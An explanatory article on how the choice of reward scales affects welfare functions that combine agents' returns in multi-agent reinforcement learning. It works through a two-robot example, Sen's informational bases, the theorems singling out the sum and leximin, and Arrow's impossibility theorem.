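# Comparing and normalizing agents' returns before combining them in a welfare function

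## Rewards, returns and why adding them up needs a common scale

In reinforcement learning, an agent (a program that acts in some environment) learns from a reward, a number it receives after each step. A designer chooses the rule that sets the reward, so that better outcomes give higher rewards. Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several agents into one environment, where each agent's reward depends on what the others do. A welfare function measures how well the whole group is doing by combining the agents' results into one number. The most familiar welfare function adds the results up. This treats a point of reward for one agent as worth the same as a point for another, but the designer usually chose the two scales separately, without intending them to be compared.

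### From rewards to a welfare function

The standard model is the Markov game. At each step the environment is in some state and every agent picks an action. The actions together determine each agent's reward and the chances of the next state. A policy is one agent's rule for picking actions, and a joint policy is a rule of behaviour for all the agents together. Agent i's return under a joint policy π is the reward it can expect over time:

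u_i(π) = E[r_i(0) + γ·r_i(1) + γ²·r_i(2) + …]

Here r_i(t) is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Some designers instead use the undiscounted total over an episode (a run that ends) or the average per step. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Dodwadmath and Maghsudi, 2025) defines the group's problem as finding the joint policy π that maximizes φ(J_1(π), …, J_N(π)), where the J's are the returns and φ is the welfare function, which the designer supplies.

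Some joint policies can be compared without a welfare function. One joint policy is a Pareto improvement on another if it lowers no agent's return and raises at least one. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) uses the prisoner's dilemma, where two agents get 1 each if both defect and 3 each if both cooperate. Mutual cooperation is a Pareto improvement on mutual defection, although each agent does better by defecting whatever the other does. Checking this only requires comparing each agent's returns with each other, not with another agent's. But most choices help one agent and hurt another, so choosing requires weighing the gain against the loss.

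Three welfare functions do most of this work: the sum of the returns, the minimum (the return of the worst-off agent) and the product, which economists call Nash welfare. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) treats them as members of one family, the generalized p-mean:

((u_1^p + … + u_N^p) / N)^(1/p)

At p = 1 this is the average, which ranks joint policies as the sum does. At p = 0 it is the geometric mean, which ranks them as the product does, and at p = −∞ it is the minimum. Lower values of p give more weight to the agents with the lowest returns. The definition covers only strictly positive returns, and this restriction matters most for the product.

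It also matters whether the welfare function is applied before or after averaging over runs. Suppose a coin flip decides which of two agents gets 10 and which gets nothing. Each agent's expected return is 5, so the minimum of the expected returns is 5. But the minimum in every run is 0, so the expected minimum is 0. Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making*, call the first calculation "scalarised expected returns" and the second "expected scalarised returns". With a sum instead of a minimum, both give 10. A return is already an expectation, so a welfare function of returns is a case of scalarised expected returns.

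### What a new scale does to a single agent

A designer can describe the same task with different numbers. Suppose an agent's return u becomes au + b, where a > 0. For any two joint policies π and π′, au(π) + b exceeds au(π′) + b exactly when u(π) exceeds u(π′), because b cancels and dividing by a positive number preserves the inequality. So whatever the other agents do, this agent's best policy stays the same. *After Cooperation Is Learned* (Hao, Yue and colleagues, 2026) states that multiplying all rewards by a positive factor preserves preferences between fixed joint policies, best responses and Nash equilibria (joint policies from which no agent gains by departing alone).

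Replacing a utility function u with au + b, where a is positive, also leaves an agent's choices between lotteries unchanged, since the expected value of au + b is a times the expected value of u, plus b. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of expected utility allows this freedom. Shilov, Nax and Bolognani (2026) point out in *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* that an agent's preferences over lotteries fix its utility function only up to a positive factor and a constant, and that each agent has its own factor and constant.

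Even when changing the scale of rewards leaves the best policies unchanged, it may affect how well a learning algorithm finds them. Hao and colleagues took agents that already cooperated in two small games and kept training them with larger rewards. In one design, the part of the network that predicts returns could alter features that the part choosing actions also used, and cooperation was more likely to break down at higher reward scales. When the researchers prevented those alterations, cooperation mostly held in the same games.

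Adding a constant to an agent's rewards needs more care than multiplying them by a positive factor. If a designer adds c to the reward at every step, the total over an episode of T steps rises by c·T. When every episode has the same length, this offset is fixed and doesn't change which policy is best. When the agent's behaviour affects T, the constant gives the agent an incentive to prolong the episode or cut it short. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a grid on which an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. A three-step route earns −3 and a ten-step detour earns −10, so the shorter route is better. Adding 2 to the reward at each step changes these totals to +3 and +10, and the best policy is then to avoid the goal altogether. Doubling the original rewards would give −6 and −20, and the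 shorter route would still be better.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes one repair, which is to treat the end of an episode as a move into a state that the agent never leaves and where the reward is 0 at every step. All episodes then last forever. If the designer adds a constant c to every reward, including those in this final state, each policy's discounted return rises by c/(1 − γ) and the ranking of policies does not change. Adding c only to the rewards before the final state can still distort the ranking.

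Some additions that vary from step to step are safe. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that a designer may assign every state a number, called its potential, and add to the reward for each move the difference in potential between the two states. Over a whole run these differences cancel except for the potentials of the first and last states, so if the start is fixed and the final state has potential zero, the return again shifts by a constant. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, any other addition may make a worse policy look best.

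### Four joint policies and a change of units

Imagine two robots that share a loading dock. Agent 1 earns 1 point for each parcel it delivers, agent 2 earns 1 point for each crate of ten bottles it packs, and they compete for the dock. The shift has a fixed length, so the problem with constants does not arise. There are four joint policies. Under D, the default outcome, both robots stand idle.

| Joint policy | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Sum | Minimum | Product | Sum with agent 2's rewards × 10 |
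|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 10 | 1 | 11 | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| B | 6 | 3 | 9 | 3 | 18 | 36 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 42 |

A, B and C are all Pareto improvements on D. None of the three is a Pareto improvement on another, because each step from A to B to C lowers agent 1's return and raises agent 2's. A has the highest sum of returns, and B has the highest minimum and the highest product.

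Now the designer counts bottles instead of crates, which multiplies agent 2's rewards by 10. C now has the highest sum, and A drops from first place to third. Yet under each joint policy the robots still move the same parcels and crates. Agent 1 still ranks the policies A, B, C, D, and agent 2 still ranks them C, B, A, D. Agent 2's attitude to gambles is also unchanged. For example, it is still indifferent between B for certain and a gamble with a two-thirds chance of C and a one-third chance of A, since both were worth 3 crates before and are worth 30 bottles now.

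The policy with the highest minimum also changes, from B to A. In the new units, agent 1 has the lower number under B and C, and the two agents tie at 10 under A, so a rule meant to protect the worst-off now favours the working policy under which agent 2 packs the fewest crates. The product is still highest under B, because the change of units multiplies every policy's product by 10, but it depends on which outcome counts as zero. Each rule relies on a different kind of comparison between agents.

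The same problem arises in game theory, where the price of anarchy measures how much a group loses when everyone acts selfishly. It is the best welfare the group could reach divided by the welfare at its worst equilibrium. Shilov and colleagues work through a two-player game in which this ratio is 3/2 when welfare is the sum of the payoffs. Multiplying the first player's payoffs by 3 leaves the equilibrium unchanged but raises the ratio to 13/8. When welfare is the product of the payoffs, the ratio is 9/4 before and after. Engineers also try to minimize the price of anarchy when they design tolls or the payoffs of automated systems, so a design based on the summed version may depend partly on the units chosen for the payoffs.

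### A scale is an exchange rate

Ten is only one possible factor. Let w be the number of parcels that count for as much as one crate, and rank the joint policies by u1 + w·u2. The scores, with the original returns, are

A: 10 + w  
B: 6 + 3w  
C: 2 + 4w

and D scores 0, which is never enough for any positive w. A beats B as long as 10 + w is greater than 6 + 3w, that is, while w is below 2. B beats C as long as 6 + 3w is greater than 2 + 4w, that is, while w is below 4. So A wins when w is below 2, B wins between 2 and 4, and C wins above 4. At w = 2, A and B tie at 12, and at w = 4, B and C tie at 18.

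These thresholds are exchange rates between crates and parcels. Moving from A to B takes 4 parcels from agent 1 and gives agent 2 another 2 crates, so it is an improvement if a crate is worth more than 2 parcels. Moving from B to C takes another 4 parcels from agent 1 but gives agent 2 only one more crate, so a crate must be worth more than 4 parcels.

A designer who uses a plain sum never writes down w, but there is one all the same. Let the designer record agent 1's return as a1·u1 + b1 and agent 2's as a2·u2 + b2, with both factors positive. The sum is

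a1·(u1 + (a2/a1)·u2) + (b1 + b2)

The last bracket adds the same amount to every joint policy's score, and the factor a1 in front multiplies all the scores equally, so neither affects the ranking. That leaves the ratio a2/a1, which is w. Counting crates sets w to 1, and counting bottles sets it to 10. Setting it to 3 would have selected B. The designer can therefore make any of the three joint policies rank first by choosing the unit for agent 2's work, without deciding how many parcels a crate is worth.

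The decision can be put off. Rădulescu and colleagues discuss settings where nobody knows the right weights while the agents are still learning, and where it makes sense to compute a convex coverage set, which is a set of policies that contains a best one for every possible choice of linear weights. In the example that set is A, B and C. A convex coverage set can also exclude policies that are not Pareto-dominated. Suppose a fifth joint policy had returns (3, 3.5). None of the other four is a Pareto improvement on it, but no value of w would select it, because B beats it whenever w is below 6 and C beats it whenever w is above 2. Leaving it out loses little if the robots can toss a coin between B and C before the shift, because that gives expected returns of (4, 3.5). Somebody still has to choose among A, B and C, which requires at least a view on whether w lies below 2, between 2 and 4,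 or above 4.

### Teams with one shared reward

Much of the research on cooperative agents avoids this problem because it gives all the agents the same reward function. Then u1 = u2 = u under every joint policy, and the weighted sum is (1 + w)·u, so every positive w selects the same policy. The minimum is u, and where returns are positive the product ranks policies as u does. Rescaling the shared reward changes every agent's return by the same factor, so it reverses no rankings. Garrido-Merchán notes more generally that in such games Pareto optimality and welfare maximization both reduce to maximizing the shared reward, which gives the team an unambiguous objective. The remaining difficulty is coordination, since agents that act separately must settle on the same joint policy when several are equally good.

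It matters where the shared reward came from, though. If both robots earn a point for each complete order that leaves the building, the reward is a single quantity from the start, but other shared rewards combine several. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a team-average model in which agents have different, possibly private, reward functions and the team maximizes their mean. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), a set of test environments for agents with partly conflicting interests, offers a cooperative setting that gives every agent the average of all payoffs. For the two robots, the average under A, B and C is 5.5, 4.5 and 3 if agent 2's reward counts crates, and 10, 18 and 21 if it counts bottles. Trained on that average, both robots would aim for A in the first case and C in the second. The average still depends on an exchange rate between their rewards, which whoever chose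 the units set beforehand.

*Coopetition-Gym v1* also has an integrated setting that makes the weighting more explicit. In this setting, an agent's reward is its own payoff plus each other agent's payoff times a coefficient. With two agents, the coefficient in agent 1's reward has the same role as w. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) observes that training one central policy for all agents requires a single reward, which is easy to get when the agents share one but may be impossible to define when their interests differ. Two agents' rewards can always be added, but there may be no reason to prefer one w to another.

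## What a welfare function must be able to compare

Not every welfare function requires an exchange rate between agents' returns. Using the minimum, for example, only requires knowing which agent is worst off. In the 1970s the economist Amartya Sen developed a way to check which comparisons between people a welfare function relies on, and it applies to agents' returns with little change.

### Sen's social welfare functional

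In 1951 Kenneth Arrow had asked how a society could rank its options knowing only how each person ranks them. Sen's social welfare functional instead takes a table with a number for each person under each alternative, and returns a ranking of the alternatives. For the two robots at the loading dock, the table holds both robots' returns under the joint policies A, B, C and D. The functional must rank the policies for this table and for any other table it might receive.

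Tables with different numbers can express the same facts. *Ethics without numbers* (Nebel, 2023) compares well-being with mass, whose number depends on the unit: an object's mass is 2 in kilograms and 2,000 in grams. Two tables are informationally equivalent if they express the same facts in different numbers. Sen's information invariance requires equivalent tables to yield the same ranking. To apply this requirement, a designer must first state which changes to the numbers preserve the information, and that statement is the informational basis. If agent 2's scale is arbitrary, the table in bottles is equivalent to the table in crates, and a rule that ranks the policies differently in the two tables depends on the choice of unit.

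The requirement is easy to test if the functional meets three more conditions. It must produce a ranking for every possible table. It must rank two joint policies equally if every agent has the same return under both. And its ranking of two policies must depend only on the agents' returns under those two, a condition called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) states that when there are at least three alternatives, these conditions imply that a single ranking of lists of numbers settles every case. Whether (10, 1) ranks above (6, 3), for example, doesn't depend on which policies produce those returns or which other policies are available. The requirement can therefore be tested by applying a permitted change to two lists and checking whether their order flips.

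### Seven informational bases

*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) distinguishes three kinds of comparison: of levels, of units and with zero. Comparing levels means judging whether agent 1 with 6 parcels is better off than agent 2 with 3 crates. Comparing units means judging whether agent 2's gain of 2 crates between A and B outweighs agent 1's loss of 4 parcels. Comparing with zero means judging whether an agent is above or below a neutral point, such as standing idle. An informational basis supports a comparison if no permitted change can reverse it.

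The table below covers the sum, the product and four other kinds of rule. Maximin ranks joint policies by the minimum return. Leximin does the same but breaks ties by the second-worst-off agent's return, then the third's, and so on. A generalized Gini rule sorts the agents from worst off to best off and adds up their returns, with larger weights for the worse-off. "Power means" refers to the p-means other than the average, the geometric mean and the minimum. The product and the power means need positive returns.

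| Informational basis | Permitted change to agent i's return | What remains comparable between agents | Rules that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal, non-comparable | f_i(u_i), a separate increasing function for each agent | Nothing | None of the six |
| Cardinal, non-comparable | a_i·u_i + b_i | Nothing | None of the six |
| Unit comparable | a·u_i + b_i | Gains and losses | Sum |
| Level comparable | f(u_i), one increasing function for all | Levels | Maximin, leximin |
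| Fully comparable cardinal | a·u_i + b | Levels, gains and losses | Sum, maximin, leximin, generalized Gini |
| Ratio scale, separate factors | a_i·u_i | Proportional gains and losses, position relative to zero | Nash product |
| Ratio scale, common factor | a·u_i | Levels, gains and losses, ratios, position relative to zero | All six |

Blackorby and Bossert work out many of these entries, and short calculations give the rest. As with the two robots, the sum's ranking does not change when agents have separate offsets and a common factor, nor does the product's ranking when they have separate factors. A common factor and a common offset keep the agents in the same order from worst off to best off, so a generalized Gini score changes only by a factor and a constant, which preserves its ranking. When nothing is comparable between agents, the only rules possible under Arrow's impossibility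 theorem and Sen's extension of it are those that follow a single agent.

When more of the information in agents' returns is treated as meaningful, fewer transformations of those returns have to leave the welfare ranking unchanged, so more welfare functions are admissible. Shilov and colleagues conclude that, in games, the degree of comparability a designer accepts determines which forms of welfare function are admissible.

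### The rules on the running example

The table shows the winners among A, B and C after several changes to the robots' returns. The Gini rule gives the lower return three times the weight of the higher one. The power mean has p = 1/2, so it ranks policies by the sum of the square roots of the returns.

| Change | Returns under A, B, C | Sum | Maximin | Gini | Product | Power mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
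| None | (10, 1), (6, 3), (2, 4) | A | B | B | B | B |
| Agent 2's returns × 10 | (10, 10), (6, 30), (2, 40) | C | A | B | B | B |
| Agent 1's returns − 6 | (4, 1), (0, 3), (−4, 4) | A | A | A | Not defined | Not defined |
| Both agents' returns + 5 | (15, 6), (11, 8), (7, 9) | A | B | B | A | A |
| Square root of both | (3.16, 1), (2.45, 1.73), (1.41, 2) | B | B | B | B | B |

Subtracting 6 from agent 1's returns doesn't change how the sum ranks the policies. But the lowest returns under A, B and C become 1, 0 and −4, so maximin now selects A instead of B. Each robot behaves as before under every policy. The subtraction has only changed which robot counts as worse off under B, and maximin depends on that comparison.

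A rule can also fail without changing its winner. When agent 2's returns are multiplied by 10, the Gini rule and the power mean still rank B first, but both switch from ranking A above C to ranking C above A. If B were unavailable, the choice between A and C would depend on whether the designer counted crates or bottles.

The product's move to A when both agents gain 5 points has a simple explanation. If a designer adds b to both returns, the product becomes

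(u1 + b)·(u2 + b) = u1·u2 + b·(u1 + u2) + b²

The last term is the same for every policy, and the middle term is b times the sum, so the ranking depends more on the sum as b grows. In this example, A overtakes B once b exceeds 4. A bonus of half a point per step over a ten-step shift would make b equal to 5, which is enough to put A ahead even though the bonus gives neither robot a reason to act differently.

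Measuring returns from a baseline removes separate offsets. *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (2025), a traffic-control paper distinct from Shilov and colleagues' similarly titled one, measures each driver's savings against a reservation cost. It finds that when drivers share a unit of cost but not a baseline, the admissible welfare functions of these savings belong to the Atkinson family, which is closely related to the power means. In the robot example, the subtraction also moves D to (−6, 0), so the gains over D are still (10, 1), (6, 3) and (2, 4), and maximin applied to these gains still chooses B. But the ranking of A and B now depends on the returns under D, which violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Multiplying agent 2's returns by 10 also still changes the choice to A.

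### What singles out the sum

In 1977 Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers proved that if agents' gains and losses are comparable but their levels aren't, ranking outcomes by the sum of returns is the only method that also satisfies strong Pareto and anonymity. Strong Pareto means that raising one agent's return without lowering any other's is an improvement. Anonymity means that swapping the agents' returns makes no difference.

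To prove this for two agents, take (5, 1) and (3, 3), which have the same total, and suppose (5, 1) is better. Subtracting 2 from agent 1's returns and adding 2 to agent 2's is a permitted change, and it turns the two lists into (3, 3) and (1, 5). So (3, 3) must be better than (1, 5), which makes (5, 1) better than (1, 5). But anonymity requires those two to be equally good. Supposing (5, 1) is worse leads to a similar contradiction, so (5, 1) and (3, 3) must tie. A list with a higher total, such as (6, 1), is better than (5, 1) by strong Pareto and therefore better than (3, 3). The same steps work for any two lists.

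*Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* (Roberts, 2006) gives the version without anonymity. If the rule need only respect unanimous preferences and avoid having a dictator, the possible rules are weighted sums in which no weight is negative and at least two are positive. The rule may break ties between equal sums in some other way. Adding anonymity makes the weights equal.

For the robots, anonymity sets the exchange rate. It treats 5 parcels and 1 crate as equal to 1 parcel and 5 crates, so a crate is worth one parcel. If the table counts bottles instead of crates, the same axiom makes a bottle worth one parcel. The theorem shows that the welfare function must be a weighted sum, but not that the units in the designer's table are the right ones for equal weights.

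Nebel makes a related objection to the proof. If levels aren't comparable, it makes no sense to say that agent 2 has agent 1's level, so the agents can't swap levels. They can, however, swap gains. An anonymity axiom for gains would require that if agent 1 gains some amount and agent 2 loses some amount, the verdict stays the same when the agents trade places. Nebel proves that this axiom and strong Pareto together yield the sum, without any invariance requirement. But the axiom is so close to the conclusion that the theorem gives little independent support for adding returns.

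Comparing gains also requires knowing how large they are, not just which is larger. Suppose a change benefits agent 1 by more than it harms either agent 2 or agent 3. The changes in utility might be +5, −4 and −3, for a net loss of 2, or +10, −4 and −3, for a net gain of 3. The order of sizes is the same in both cases. Roberts proves that any rule limited to the order of the gains and losses between the two policies being compared must give two agents equal weight and ignore everyone else. The usual theorem avoids this because utilities already contain the sizes, which one can work out by comparing gains and losses across many other alternatives. Sen's independence condition allows this use of other alternatives because it applies only after the utility numbers are fixed.

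### What singles out leximin

If levels are comparable but gains aren't, a rule cannot weigh one agent's gain against another's loss. From A to B, agent 1 drops from 10 to 6 and agent 2 rises from 1 to 3. A common increasing function could send 1, 3, 6 and 10 to 1, 3, 99 and 100, making agent 1's loss 1 and agent 2's gain 2. Another could send them to 1, 3, 6 and 1,000, making the loss 994 and leaving the gain at 2. Both functions preserve the order of all four levels, so the rule must rank A and B the same way in both cases.

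Blackorby and Bossert report that with anonymity, continuity (small changes in returns don't cause jumps in the ranking) and the requirement that a gain for everyone is an improvement, the only remaining rules rank outcomes by the return of the agent in one fixed position, which can be the worst-off, the best-off or somewhere between. Maximin uses the worst-off agent's return. It ranks (0, 0) and (0, 5) equally, so it violates strong Pareto. Leximin ranks (0, 5) higher, but it violates continuity.

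For three or more agents, d'Aspremont and Gevers showed that leximin is the only rule consistent with level comparability and four axioms:

- strong Pareto;
- anonymity;
- separability, meaning that agents whose returns are the same under two policies have no influence on how those policies rank;
- minimal equity, meaning that in at least one case where a worse-off agent gains and a better-off agent loses but stays ahead, the change is not for the worse.

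Leximax, which puts the best-off agent first, would also qualify without minimal equity. So even a very weak preference for equality leads to absolute priority for the worst-off, because a rule that can only compare levels can't weigh one agent's gain against another's loss.

When both levels and gains are comparable, these four axioms allow leximin and rules that rank outcomes by their sums whenever the sums differ. They exclude generalized Gini rules, which violate separability because an unaffected agent's level can change the others' ranks and therefore their weights. Replacing minimal equity with continuity leaves only the sum, a result that Blackorby and Bossert credit to Eric Maskin.

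Roberts points out that even full comparability leaves little choice of welfare function. Suppose a designer considers (10, 10) exactly as good as (8, 14). Rescaling both agents' returns by a common factor and offset must not change the ranking, so (10, 10) must also be as good as (9, 12) and (6, 18). In each case, the second agent gains twice what the first loses, so the designer cannot require a higher ratio of gain to loss as inequality grows. A rule that does so needs a fixed reference point, such as a meaningful zero.

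### The dispute over invariance

Sen himself saw a difficulty with the invariance requirement. If every number in a table doubles, either everyone is twice as well off or the designer has halved the unit of measurement. A functional that takes only numbers as input must rank the options the same way in both cases, even though a real doubling of welfare might be a reason to change the ranking and a change of unit is not.

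Morreau and Weymark (2016), in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, construct a case where the ranking should depend on the measurement scale as well as the numbers. Their rule adds up welfare if everyone reaches an acceptable minimum under both alternatives, and otherwise applies maximin. They suggest reading welfare as life expectancy. With a minimum of 25 years, lives of 40 and 70 years rank above lives of 50 and 50, because 110 is more than 100. If every life were half as long, the options would be (20, 35) and (25, 25). Someone would then fall short of 25 years, so maximin would apply and the second option would win. Measured in half-years, these shorter lives are again (40, 70) and (50, 50), but the second option should still win. Sen's independence condition doesn't allow the two rankings to differ, because it requires the same numbers to produce the same ranking.

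Their solution adds the measurement scales to the functional's input. The independence condition then applies only to tables on the same scale, and the invariance requirement applies only when the scale changes but the facts stay the same. In the example, switching to half-years raises the minimum from 25 to 50 but changes no verdict. This makes the earlier theorems much weaker. On any one scale, a designer may pick any ranking that satisfies the other axioms, and invariance requires only the equivalent ranking on other scales. For unit-comparable welfare, strong Pareto and anonymity no longer imply ranking by the sum. When everyone uses the same scale, they imply only that the ranking treats agents symmetrically and favours higher returns.

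Nebel makes the functional's input each person's actual amount of well-being under each alternative, rather than a number representing it. Changing the unit of measurement leaves this input unchanged, so no invariance requirement is needed to stop the choice of unit from affecting the result. Doubling every entry is then a real change in how well off people are, not just a change of numbers, and a rule may respond to it.

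One of Nebel's examples is a rule that ranks outcomes by how many people are above a certain level of well-being and uses leximin only to break ties. The rule needs only comparisons of levels, but it is neither leximin nor leximax. Nebel compares it to a rock collector who keeps only minerals above a certain hardness on the Mohs scale. That scale only ranks minerals by hardness, and the collector needs nothing more than the ranking to apply the cut-off. *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* has a related aim for concepts that combine several dimensions, such as biodiversity. It tries to defuse an impossibility theorem about combining different types of scale.

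Defenders of invariance can reply, without relying on numbers, that if everyone's well-being doubled and every comparison between people and alternatives stayed the same, nobody could ever tell. A ranking that depended on such a difference would be unknowable, and perhaps there is no difference at all. Nebel answers that we may be able to judge some alternatives better than others before knowing exactly how well off everyone is, and that those judgements can then count as evidence about amounts of well-being. Nebel concedes that, other things being equal, a theory without special levels is simpler and therefore preferable.

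The reply is weaker for the robots, as long as we are asking about what they do. Anyone can check whether they moved 10 parcels or 20 during the shift, so a rule may treat the two cases differently without relying on anything undetectable.

### An exchange rate with units

Nebel proposes that constants in a welfare function can carry units, as many constants in physics do. A substance's half-life, for example, is the same whether one writes it as 1 hour or 60 minutes, and it doesn't give time a natural unit. Nebel's earlier paper *Aggregation Without Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being* (2022) applies the idea to the weights in John Harsanyi's argument for a weighted sum of utilities. Nebel argues that if the weights are constants with units, the weighted sum requires no comparison of well-being between people.

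This kind of sum divides each agent's gain or loss by a constant for that agent, measured in the same units as that agent's returns, and adds the results. If the constants are 3 parcels for agent 1 and 1 crate for agent 2, moving from A to B scores −4/3 + 2/1, which is positive, so B is better than A. Moving from B to C scores −4/3 + 1/1, which is negative, so B is better than C. If the designer counts bottles instead of crates, agent 2's constant becomes 10 bottles and the move from A to B scores −4/3 + 20/10, the same as before. The exchange rate w is 3 parcels per crate, or 0.3 parcels per bottle.

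On this view, the earlier switch from A to C was a conversion error. The designer changed the unit of agent 2's returns but left w at 1, which turned an exchange rate of 1 parcel per crate into 1 parcel per bottle. Stating the units of w prevents that mistake but doesn't explain why the rate should be 3 parcels per crate. The ranking depends on that rate, whether or not one calls it a comparison of well-being.

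The comparison with physics is weaker here because no experiment on the robots can show how many parcels a crate is worth, whereas a laboratory can measure a half-life. Nebel's answer about judging alternatives directly suggests one way to find out. If a designer is sure that B is better than both A and C, that judgment puts w between 2 and 4 parcels per crate.

A designer who knows the exchange rate only roughly can still rank some alternatives. Sen's theory of partial comparability, which Roberts describes, ranks two alternatives only if their order is the same under every exchange rate compatible with the evidence. In Sen's example, Nero surely gained less from the burning of Rome than the other Romans lost in total, and we can judge this without a precise exchange rate. If the designer knows only that w is between 1 and 3, B ranks above C and all three working policies rank above D, but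 A cannot be ranked against B or C.

To use constants with units, someone must also know what units the rewards are in. If one robot's reward counts parcels and the other's counts crates, the conversion is simple. But many reward functions combine bonuses and penalties that a designer adjusted until training worked, and another designer may have no record of what a point stands for. Nebel rejects a rule that picks arbitrary numbers to represent each person's ranking and adds them up, comparing it to ranking objects by their mass in grams plus their height in inches. Adding undocumented rewards comes close to this. For a constant with units to help, someone has to tie a point of each agent's reward to something identifiable, such as one delivered parcel, and update the constant whenever the reward scale changes. A training program that receives only the numbers cannot do this, so its welfare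 function is safe only under the changes that the table of informational bases permits.

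## Why cardinal returns alone do not escape Arrow's theorem

None of the six rules in the table of informational bases works when each agent's returns have their own arbitrary scale and offset. Such returns still contain more than a ranking, because they show how large an agent's gain from one change is relative to its gain from another. But Sen proved in 1970 that this extra information doesn't help a rule that satisfies the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

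### Arrow's conditions for agents and policies

Sen's proof builds on Arrow's impossibility theorem, which applies when there are at least two agents and at least three joint policies. Baccelli (2022), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, states it for rules that turn a table of numbers into a ranking. For agents and policies, the conditions are:

- universal domain: the rule ranks the policies for every possible table of returns;
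- weak Pareto: if every agent has a higher return under one policy than under another, that policy ranks higher;
- non-dictatorship: there is no agent whose own ranking the rule always adopts;
- independence of irrelevant alternatives: the ranking of two policies depends only on the agents' returns under those two;
- ordinal returns without comparisons: if each agent ranks the policies the same way in two tables, the rule gives both tables the same ranking.

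No rule meets all five conditions. Arrow combined the last two into one, which requires that the group's ranking of two policies depend only on how each agent ranks those two. By keeping them separate, we can ask what happens when returns contain more information than each agent's ranking of the policies.

To prove this for two agents, suppose agent 1 prefers policy A to B, agent 2 prefers B to A, and the rule ranks A above B. By the last two conditions, it must rank A above B in every table where the agents disagree in this way. Now take a table in which agent 1 ranks the policies A, B, C and agent 2 ranks them B, C, A. The rule ranks A above B, and weak Pareto requires it to rank B above C, so it ranks A above C although agent 2 prefers C. By the same two conditions, it does so in every table where agent 1 prefers A to C and agent 2 prefers C to A. Similar steps with other orders show that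 the rule follows agent 1's preference whenever the agents disagree about a pair of policies.

Declaring a tie doesn't help. Suppose the rule ties A and B whenever agent 1 prefers A and agent 2 prefers B. If agent 1 ranks A, C, B and agent 2 ranks B, A, C, then weak Pareto requires A to rank above C, so B, which ties with A, also ranks above C. Agent 1 prefers C to B, so agent 2 has won a dispute and must win all the others. That includes the dispute between A and B, which contradicts the tie.

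In the loading dock example, this rules out a compromise. Agent 1 ranks the working policies A, B, C, and agent 2 ranks them C, B, A. Whichever agent's ranking prevails when they disagree, that agent gets its favourite, so B can never come first.

### Sen's proof step

Sen replaced the last condition with a weaker one. The rule may now use the sizes of the returns, but its ranking must stay the same when each agent's returns are rescaled and shifted separately, from u_i to a_i·u_i + b_i.

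Suppose an agent has returns u(A) and u(B) in one table and v(A) and v(B) in another, and that it ranks A and B in the same order in both. Then the change u → a·u + b turns the first pair into the second if

a = (v(A) − v(B)) / (u(A) − u(B)) and b = v(A) − a·u(A).

The factor a is positive because the two differences have the same sign. (If the agent is indifferent between A and B in both tables, adding a constant is enough.) For example, agent 1's returns of 10 under A and 6 under B become 100 and 99 when a = 1/4 and b = 97.5. Agent 2's returns of 1 and 3 become 0 and 1,000 when a = 500 and b = −500. Moving from A to B originally lowered agent 1's return by 4 and raised agent 2's by 2. With the new numbers, the same move lowers agent 1's return by 1 and raises agent 2's by 1,000.

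The rule must still rank A and B as it did before, because only factors and offsets have changed. It must also rank them the same way in any other table with returns of (100, 0) under A and (99, 1,000) under B. The entries for C and D may be completely different, but under independence they cannot affect how the rule ranks A and B. By the same argument, the rule ranks A and B the same way in any two tables that match on each agent's order of A and B. Only those orders can matter, so Arrow's theorem applies. Baccelli quotes Sen's remark to the same effect, that cardinality alone does not seem to solve the problem.

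Cardinal returns add information beyond each agent's ranking only when at least three policies are compared. For agent 1, the return of B is halfway between those of C and A, and for agent 2 it is two-thirds of the way from A to C. These fractions stay the same however each agent's returns are rescaled. But a rule that may look at only two policies has just one difference in returns for each agent, and no other difference for that agent to compare it with.

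A designer might object, as the economist Paul Samuelson did in defending welfare economics, that there is only one table to rank, so the rule need not cover every possible table. Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, recounts that two 1976 papers responded with impossibility theorems for a single set of preferences. These theorems assume neutrality, the requirement that a rule treat every pair of alternatives alike. If the rule puts B above A because agent 2 prefers B and agent 1 prefers A, it must put C above B for the same reason, so B again cannot come first. Samuelson replied with an example about dividing 100 chocolates between two people, where neutrality is unconvincing because it matters how much each person already has. A designer can reject neutrality on similar grounds. But a single task can still produce more than one table, since the designer can record the returns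 in crates or in bottles.

### Three ways to block the step

Sen's step multiplies each agent's returns by a separate factor, shifts the offsets, and then ignores C and D. A rule can escape Arrow's theorem if it does not allow any one of these operations.

The step fails if the agents must share a common factor, because it requires a factor of 1/4 for agent 1 and 500 for agent 2. Under a common factor, agent 1's loss between A and B remains twice agent 2's gain, and the sum can depend on that ratio. Comparable levels also block the step. In the original numbers, both of agent 1's returns are higher than both of agent 2's, while in the new ones agent 2's 1,000 is the highest. No single increasing function applied to both agents' returns could produce that change, so maximin also escapes the theorem.

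A fixed zero point removes the offsets. Agent 1's returns must then stay in the ratio 10 to 6, and no factor turns them into 100 and 99. Baccelli points out that the proof needs both the factor and the constant, and that rules meeting Arrow's other conditions therefore exist for positive returns even when each agent has its own factor. Under some further technical restrictions, all of them rank policies by

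u1^α · u2^β

with positive exponents, and equal exponents give the Nash product. Taking logarithms shows why this works. Since log(a·u) = log a + log u, a free factor for each agent becomes a free offset, and the product becomes a sum, which separate offsets don't affect. Hammond (1996), in *Roberts' Weak Welfarism Theorem*, mentions this use of logarithms and notes that it needs values that are all strictly positive or all strictly negative.

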